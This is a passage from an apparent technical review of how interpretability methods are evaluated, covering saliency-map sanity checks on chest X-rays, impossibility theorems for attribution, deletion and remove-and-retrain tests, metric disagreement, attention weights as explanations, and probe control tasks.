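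They asked whether each map located the disease better than a single average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, whether it changed when they randomized the weights, and whether two separately trained networks of the same design gave similar maps. Each cell in the table gives the result for pneumothorax and then for pneumonia.

| Method | Beats the average outline or box | Passes randomization | Repeatable after retraining |
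|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes |

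XRAI, which uses integrated gradients to score whole regions of an image, was the only method to beat the average outline or box. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the marked pixels match the disease, was 0.224 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.142 for the average outline and 0.404 for a network trained to draw outlines. But XRAI failed the randomization test on both datasets. SmoothGrad passed the randomization test for pneumonia but located the disease better with random weights than with trained ones.

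The results for guided backpropagation probably do not contradict the 2018 paper, though they seem to. Arun and colleagues judged each method only after randomizing every layer, including the early ones that guided backpropagation depends on. They also set a separate threshold for each method, equal to the average SSIM between the trained network's maps for different X-rays. A noisy method such as the gradient produces very different maps for different X-rays, so its threshold is low and hard to get under. Chest X-rays also look very similar, which presumably raises the threshold for methods that copy the picture.

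Repeatability conflicts with the randomization test, because a method that ignored the weights would fail that test but give the same map after retraining. Even faithful maps may differ between two equally accurate networks, since the networks may have learned to use different signs of disease. For SmoothGrad, the SSIM between the two trained networks' pneumothorax maps was only 0.18. Differences as large as those between the tagged and normal networks in the 2022 study can therefore arise without any planted signal, though that study used different images and networks.

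Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), suggests the condition but may lie mostly outside the outline. A faithful map of a network that relied on the tube would therefore score badly. They advise training a network for localization if that is the goal.

Later medical studies have had mixed results. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma, found that every method it tested passed parameter randomization, with correlations of at most about 0.25. It compared scores for seven sectors of each eye image instead of individual pixels, so its results are not directly comparable with those of pixel-level studies. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's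 accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts asked to find the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* treats the randomization test as a minimum requirement and adds that its own checks are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

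### What an attribution cannot tell a user

Experiments can cover only some models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit for a family of methods. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Suppose a model has one input x, the user's case is x = 2, and the reference input is 0. Any complete method must then return f(2) − f(0). The table shows four models whose slope can change only at x = 1.

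| Model | Formula up to 1 | Formula above 1 | Attribution at 2 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/2 | x/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B | 2x | 3 − x | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 5 − 3x | 3 − x | −4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The attribution is 1 for A, B and C, although raising x from 2 increases the output of A, lowers the output of B and doesn't change the output of C. Models B and D behave identically above 1 but have attributions of 1 and −4. The attribution depends on the model's behavior at the reference input, which is uninformative about its behavior near 2. The gradients at 2 are 0.5, −1, 0 and −1, which correctly indicate how a small increase in x affects the output of each model.

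The general theorem requires the method to be complete, here relative to the average output on the reference inputs. The method must also be what Bilodeau and colleagues call linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score must equal the score its own function would get. Linearity extends the one-input argument to many inputs.

The setting must also meet two conditions. First, some of the reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and vary freely outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and these methods give the right answer for them.

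Now suppose the user has to decide whether a model is rising or falling near x. Call the lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising models the specificity, and the lowest over all falling models the sensitivity. If the user sees only the attribution, then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the table shows why no strategy does better. A user who sees an attribution of 1 and answers "rising" with probability q is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, and these always sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two behaviours the user might want to tell apart.

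This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. Take the models f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and reference inputs split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. The slope is positive if a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only if a is above about 2.8, so the attribution gives the wrong sign for the slope about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for models of this type between 25% and 50%. The printed result omits a condition it needs, such as the reference inputs averaging zero. If all the reference inputs were 0.8, the error rate would be only about 2%.

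They also trained ten networks on each of five tables of data, such as credit applications, and three image collections. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than guessing at showing whether to raise or lower an input, or whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The image test is less relevant to how people use heatmaps, because it evaluates one pixel at a time and people look at regions.

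*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring each input separately can fail even for much simpler models, in which a single group of inputs works together. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), deleting either input removes the whole output of 1, and so does deleting both. Two separate scores cannot add up to the right loss in all three cases. The paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead, so that x₁ and x₂ could share a single score of 1.

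Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then putting it to the model directly, by changing the input and watching the output. To find out whether an input matters, a user can try n random values within a distance δ. Suppose the output either stays at zero or changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, and cannot change faster than L times the input. By their formula, the user detects a real effect with a probability of at least

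1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never reports an effect that is not there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a probability of 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of inputs that might act together, and for a watermark of ten pixels they estimate about 20,000 tries.

A user can often do much better by choosing the change deliberately. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can erase the tag from some X-rays and see whether the predictions change, without using a saliency map. But the engineer must first suspect the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps were little help with that.

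## Checking the scores used to rank explanations

Deletion tests, also called occlusion tests, score a saliency map by erasing the pixels it ranks highest and seeing whether the classifier's prediction changes. Researchers often rank explanation methods by these scores, so the scores need checking too.

### Deleting the pixels a map ranks highest

A typical deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the map.
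2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with something meant to carry no information, such as the average colour of the dataset.
3. Run the same network on the altered image and record how far the class score has fallen.
4. Replace the next pixels, repeat, and average the falls.

If f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the class score after k of L steps, the result for one image is

(1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest should make the class score fall quickly, so a higher result is better. Some researchers instead delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, and then a lower result is better. In an insertion test, researchers start with every pixel replaced and restore the highest-ranked ones first.

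The value that replaces a deleted input can decide which explanation method scores higher, even for a linear model. For example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 5 at the input (1, 3). Gradient times input ranks x₂ first, and the gradient ranks x₁ first. Each method's score is the drop in output from 5, averaged over zero, one and two deletions, and a higher score is better. If deleting an input means setting it to zero, deleting x₂ first lowers the output to 2 and then 0, so gradient times input scores 2.67, while the gradient scores 2.33. If deleting means subtracting a random number between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.67 for gradient times input and 0.83 for the gradient.

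*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) states that, for linear models in general, replacing deleted inputs with zeros favours gradient times input and integrated gradients, while using noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. The paper's formula adds the noise, which would raise the output wherever the weight is positive, so the result requires subtracting the noise instead. In the paper's comparison of more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, the deletion rankings also changed depending on what replaced the deleted inputs.

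Insertion rankings were more stable, but, worryingly, this was because methods earned 80% of their insertion score on images far from anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion rewards whichever map makes the image look normal again soonest. They also found a trade-off, because the replacements that removed the most information produced the least familiar images.

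Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy can drop because images are unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

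### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on the altered images. A better map should lead to lower accuracy in the retrained networks. The two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector, do not use the model. The table gives the accuracy (%) after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds (Birdsnap), food (Food 101) and general objects (ImageNet).

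| Ranking used | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than random guessing. The last two rows are variants of SmoothGrad applied to the gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random, though Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

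One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value and a model uses only x₁. A perfect map marks x₁, but a new model trained without x₁ can learn the task from x₂ and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would rate the map as useless. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and they remove pixels in several stages partly to catch a late, sudden drop. They also argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

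The signs of the scores explain some of the poor results. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores stay in the image. A pixel on a husky may support "husky" a little and "wolf" more, which gives it a negative score for the husky's final probability, but a new network can still learn from it. Hooker and colleagues' figures fit this account. After they removed the 90% of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest, accuracy on Birdsnap was 65.0%, almost as high as with nothing removed. The remaining 10% had the lowest scores, which in a signed map are probably mostly negative. Squaring the scores, which removes their signs, made the three basic methods slightly better than random.

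The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If a map marks a bird's outline, the new network is trained on an image with a bird-shaped hole of uniform colour. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shapes of the removed regions carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. This information can only help the new network, so it may explain why some methods did badly, but not why VarGrad did well.

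Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. This preserves most of the original model and can be about 100 times faster than full retraining. But the frozen layers still receive images unlike their training data.

ROAR may also give a high score to a map that explains no particular network. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained small networks to mark the important parts of a photograph. One was trained with a single fixed classifier, and another with a changing pool of classifiers so that it would find regions useful to any of them. Phang and colleagues warn that the second approach may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier, yet it did better on ROAR. Both networks also passed the parameter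 randomization test, but they take the classifier's internal activations as input, so their maps would be likely to change with its weights whether or not the maps were faithful.

### Scores that disagree with each other

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether tests give consistent results. A good score must be consistent, though a consistent score may still measure the wrong thing. They left out ROAR, which cannot score individual maps, and studied three other scores on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Two were deletion scores, one removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the other the lowest-ranked. The third, called faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's score in the map.

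They treated each image as a judge ranking the explanation methods, and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The ranked methods were the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, with or without an edge detector as a fifth. The deletion scores in the table are for 100 deleted pixels.

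| Score | Replacement | α for four methods | α with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | Average colour | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Highest-ranked first | Random colours | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Lowest-ranked first | Average colour | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Lowest-ranked first | Random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | Average colour | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness | Random colours | 0.09 | 0.10 |

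Even the best value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because the edge detector's rank was more consistent than the others'. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between methods, since one could explain images of frogs well and another images of trucks. If so, a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to trust for a new image.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a score rises and falls on the same images for different explanation methods. The average correlation between methods ranged from 0.13 for the faithfulness score to 0.67 for the score based on deleting the highest-ranked pixels first.

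The different scores did not agree either. Faithfulness correlated only weakly with the score for deleting the highest-ranked pixels first, at 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the method. The scores for deleting the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels first had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77. These should be negative if both scores measure the quality of the map, because a high result is good for one order and bad for the other. They may be positive because the model easily stops recognising some images, whichever pixels are deleted. Even when only the replacement changed, from average to random colours, the correlations were just 0.57 to 0.77.

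The ranking of the methods almost reversed between the two removal orders. Gradient times input was at or near the top when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, but last when the lowest-ranked were removed first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. Both give low scores to large areas of even colour, and removing these areas hardly changes the network's output. Because an edge detector does not use the network, doing well on this test does not show that a map depends on the network at all.

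Tomsett and colleagues studied one small network and say their results show only that such scores can be unreliable. They recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own data and model, and use several scores. Sarpong and Commey add that researchers should report where the scores disagree.

### Different claims about the same model

Scores would still disagree to some extent even with perfect measurements, because they test different claims. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analysed eight scores and found that some test whether the numbers in a map predict changes in the output, others whether the marked features are necessary for the output, and others whether they are sufficient.

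Suppose a model returns the larger of 0.6x₁ and x₂x₃. All three inputs are 1, so the output is 1. One explanation marks x₁ and another marks x₂.

| Feature marked | Output with only this feature | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.6 |

x₁ is better at supporting the output alone, but the output depends more on x₂. A score for sufficiency prefers the first explanation and a score for dependence prefers the second, and both are right about the model.

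Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Their scheme covers only scores that compare one fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it leaves out ROAR. Choosing the right claim also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

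### Scores tested on explanations known to be wrong

Consistency checks cannot show whether a score ranks faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested this directly for written explanations from language models. They edited two copies of a model, mostly by giving each a new fact in its prompt. For example, they might tell one copy that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "because she is a researcher" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

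Each of seven scores was tested on how often it rated the faithful explanation higher, with 0.50 as the chance level. The tests covered four tasks and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and no score was significantly above 0.50 in all eight combinations. The most reliable score, which measures how much a model's prediction changes when its written reasoning is paraphrased, was significantly above 0.50 in five. Another score, which measures the change when the reasoning is replaced with dots, had a rate of 0.82 with one model and 0.28 with the other on the fact-checking task.

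Some scores were close to zero, which makes them look worse than they are. They can give only a yes or a no, so they often rate both explanations the same, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. The editing also seems to have failed often in a task about capital cities, where the models gave the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one more than half the time. The results for that task are therefore weak evidence against the scores.

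### Good at occlusion, bad at randomization

Binder and colleagues compared deletion with the parameter randomization test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For deletion, they took the 30 patches with the highest average scores in each map, replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and recorded how much the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on deletion. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on the parameter randomization test. Binder and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two tests to similarity measures that give noisy maps better results and to features that survive in the layers not yet randomized.

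The two tests also measure different things. Deletion changes the image to test whether the marked pixels matter to the trained network, while randomization changes the network to test whether the map depends on its weights. A method that always marks x₁ passes a deletion test for the model 5x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), but if the weights change so that the model becomes x₁ + 5x₂, the method still marks x₁ and is now wrong. A random number generator has the opposite problem, since its maps change every time but mark the right pixels only by luck.

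Guided backpropagation may do well on deletion because a trained network often uses parts of an object with strong edges, which the method marks whether or not the network uses them. Blurring the deleted patches may also raise its score, since blurring removes edges and texture but keeps colours. A good deletion score is useful to someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph a working network needs, but not to an engineer looking for damage in the network's last layers.

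Some researchers now report randomization tests alongside the scores used to rank explanations. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), for example, reports a cascading randomization test as well as deletion, insertion and localization scores, because a method can score well on those three even when its explanations depend little on the model.

### Maps designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed gradient times input so that it would pass the randomization tests. Their method computes a map for every class and compares the scores at each pixel. It keeps a positive score in the chosen class's map only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. It sets all other scores to zero.

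With competition, the map of a bird on VGG-19 went almost blank as soon as any layer was random, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird. On an MNIST network trained with shuffled labels, competition removed the shape of the digit. Adding competition to LRP also reduced the visible structure in its maps. The evidence is mostly a few example pictures. Gupta and Arora describe the maps for the trained network only as comparable in quality to those from gradient times input.

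The method passes because randomizing the weights leaves its map nearly blank, which is very different from the original. With random weights, each of k classes is equally likely to give a pixel the highest score, so Gupta and Arora put the chance that a pixel is kept at 1/k. The chance is closer to 2/k, because the method also keeps a pixel for the class that gives it the lowest negative score, but few pixels remain in either case with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A nearly blank map does not faithfully explain a random network, though, because the network's output still depends on the pixels.

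The competition also changes what the map means for a trained network. Suppose class A scores 3x₁ + 2x₂ and class B scores 4x₁. At (1, 1), A wins by 5 to 4. Gradient times input gives (3, 2) for A and (4, 0) for B, so B wins x₁ and the competitive map for A is (0, 2). Setting x₁ to zero would lower A's score from 5 to 2 but increase its lead from 1 to 2. The map is therefore a reasonable account of why A beat B, but it wrongly omits x₁ from what A's score depends on. A deletion test would rate the map differently depending on whether it measured A's score or A's lead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, likewise warns that results depend on which class's confidence researchers measure.

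A programmer could also pass the test with a much cruder trick, by blanking every guided backpropagation map for which the network's confidence is below 50%. A network with random weights would rarely be that confident, so its maps would usually be blank. Most maps from the trained network would be unchanged, and therefore no more faithful. Competition does more than this, since it uses information about the other classes, but the test cannot distinguish the two.

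Developers can optimize explanations for deletion scores in the same way. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes a ranking of features for the insertion and deletion curves, then uses the same curves to compare the result with other methods. It also measures how the explanations respond to noise in the input and in the network's layers, which gives some independent evidence. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang's finding that optimizing such a score can produce the sequence of deletions that changes the prediction most without reflecting how the model behaves.

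Gupta and Arora call for checks that disrupt the network less. Slightly changing a few weights would leave most class scores intact, so a method could not pass just by producing a blank explanation.

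## Random controls for attention weights and probes

Some language models compute attention weights as part of their normal operation. These weights set how much each word's internal representation contributes to the next step. They look like a saliency map, and researchers often displayed them as a heatmap over the text and read it as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested an earlier paper's claim that attention is "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

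### The weights behind a film review

Most of the models in this debate were text classifiers built on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers, or state, hₜ for each word. The usual version reads in both directions, so a word's state also reflects the words around it. The attention layer gives each state a positive weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The classifier's score is then

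θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ = Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ)

where θ holds the output layer's weights. The score is thus a weighted average of the scores that the separate states would get, and a final step turns it into a probability.

In one example, a reviewer calls a film a waste of time, and the classifier gives a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. The attention heatmap highlights "waste". When Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights, the median change in the output was 0.006. They also found weights that highlighted "was" instead and still produced an output of 0.01.

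The review "what a waste" shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If each state reflected only its own word, the states might score 0, 0 and −9, for a weighted total of −4.5 and a probability of 0.011. Moving the largest weight to "what" would change the total to −2.25 and the probability to 0.095. But the LSTM may carry the effect of "waste" into all three states, which might then score −4.4, −4.5 and −4.6. Any weights would then give a probability between 0.010 and 0.012, so the weights hardly matter even though "waste" still produces the prediction.

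Jain and Wallace ran these tests on classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with gradient scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.44 for IMDb film reviews, but only 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes in a dataset of baseball and hockey posts. In simpler models that computed each state from a single word, the averages were about 0.67 for the reviews and 0.75 to 0.79 for the posts. This fits the idea that the weights are a poorer guide to the importance of individual words when an LSTM mixes information from several words into each state.

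Next they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were almost as different as possible. One exception was a classifier that looked for diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When it had found diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the summary were enough to identify the disease.

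Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradient scores are not ground truth, and that the network might never produce the alternative weights itself. They still conclude that a heatmap of attention weights should not be presented as showing which words were responsible for an output.

### Equal weights, new seeds and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, took up the second of these concessions. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. The average IMDb review in their data has 179 words, and the classifier reduces it to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of 179 weights lead to the same number.

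Their first control was a network trained with equal attention weights on every word. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 0.706 on the diabetes task, compared with 0.775 for the original network. The drop was much smaller on the sports posts (0.942 to 0.934) and news articles (0.964 to 0.960). They dropped these last two datasets, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The control shows that a network can do the task without learned attention, but not that the original network ignores its attention weights, since a network trained with equal weights can compensate through its other parameters.

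For the second control, they trained eight networks that differed only in the random seed. The attention weights varied little between seeds on short film reviews (the SST dataset). But on hospital discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

They then trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's outputs with different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

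TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

TVD measures the distance between the two networks' predictions, KL measures the distance between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the KL term counts. On all four remaining datasets, this method produced networks with clearly different attention weights but almost the same F1 scores. The attention weights could not change as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions, except on SST, where they could change almost freely.

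Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the attention weights helped a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
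| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most on three datasets and practically tied on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary. This shows that the weights contain information about the task, but not that the LSTM relied on the highlighted words. A good list of emotional words might also help the simple network with film reviews, but it would not explain the LSTM.

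Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention is an explanation depends on what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can be acceptable, and people have to judge them. If it has to be the one faithful account of how the inputs led to the output, they acknowledge that the imitating networks are a reason to doubt that attention qualifies.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, found that most people in the debate over attention as explanation wanted to tell a developer which words mattered to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed for this and trace the computation back to the input words, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. The paper also warns against generalizing from text classifiers, because translation models get much worse when their attention weights are made equal.

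### Attention in larger models

Today's language models are transformers, which compute attention many times. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 28 layers with 24 sets of attention weights each, so a single heatmap shows either one of these 672 sets or an average of them.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, in effect extended the equal-weights control to transformers. They fixed the attention weights at random values that did not depend on the text and trained the rest of the model. On Yelp reviews, this model classified 92.6% correctly, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary transformer. On a task that required looking up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, it scored 11%, compared with 100% for the ordinary transformer. It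 was also clearly worse at predicting the next word. An attention heatmap is therefore more worth examining for retrieval than for sentiment classification. But even when a model needs its attention weights, they may not be a good guide to which words mattered.

Some recent studies compare attention weights with model behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, and "Do not" received 0.006 both times, so heatmaps of the weights would not have distinguished failure from compliance. Attention is still used as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences of a legal case with the highest weights and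 checks them with a deletion test.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg trace the attention debate to unstated assumptions about reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitating networks rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jain and Wallace's search depends on the assumption that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if its reasoning about them is similar. Heatmaps require a third assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently.

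Such assumptions can fail even in simple cases if applied strictly. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, a model that reads only x₁ and a model that reads only x₂ make identical predictions for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. They consider further proofs that a method is "not faithful" unproductive and would rather know how faithful it is for a particular model and task, or group of inputs. A method might be reliable enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

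*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a tolerance and a set of changes to the model's input or internal states. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance and training has prepared the model for such changes. The second condition is meant to avoid the problem that deletion tests can give the model unfamiliar inputs. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates explanations that a language model writes itself. It compares the concepts that the explanation implies were influential with the ones that change the answer when altered.

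### A random label for every word

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal activations, while the model stays fixed. For example, they might run a language model on many sentences, record the activations at each word, and train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations seem to contain grammatical information.

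But the probe is also a trained model, and it may have done the work itself. If the activations identify the word, a probe with enough capacity can memorize that "walk" is usually a verb, with no help from anything the language model knows about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real labels. "Walk" might become an adverb, and it keeps that label in every sentence.
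2. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random labels.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. Suppose probe A scores 96% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, and probe B scores 94% and 58%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 6 points for A and 36 for B. A is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached most of its score by memorizing the real labels, so B's result is better evidence about the activations. The control doesn't show whether A actually memorized the real labels.

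Hewitt and Liang tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two main layers. As a further control, they used a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings. Accuracies are percentages.

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
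| ELMo layer 1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Random network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The accuracies on real labels are within a percentage point of each other, while selectivity ranges from 4.5 to 31.4. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely reduced accuracy, so the larger probe had far more capacity than the task required. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not help here.

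By accuracy alone, layer 2 is worse than layer 1 and barely better than a random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes on layer 1 and the random network rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode there. But the random network's selectivity is 20.6 points, so high selectivity does not show that a model's layers have learned any grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the probed property, but this conclusion is safer after a comparison with a random network.

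Low selectivity can mislead too. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes for two measures of sentence structure had negative selectivity throughout the language models' training. The activations made each word easy to identify, so the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the models were learning something about structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a method that reads a model through prompts. It scored 74% on random labels, and the paper questions whether such success is due to the probe alone.

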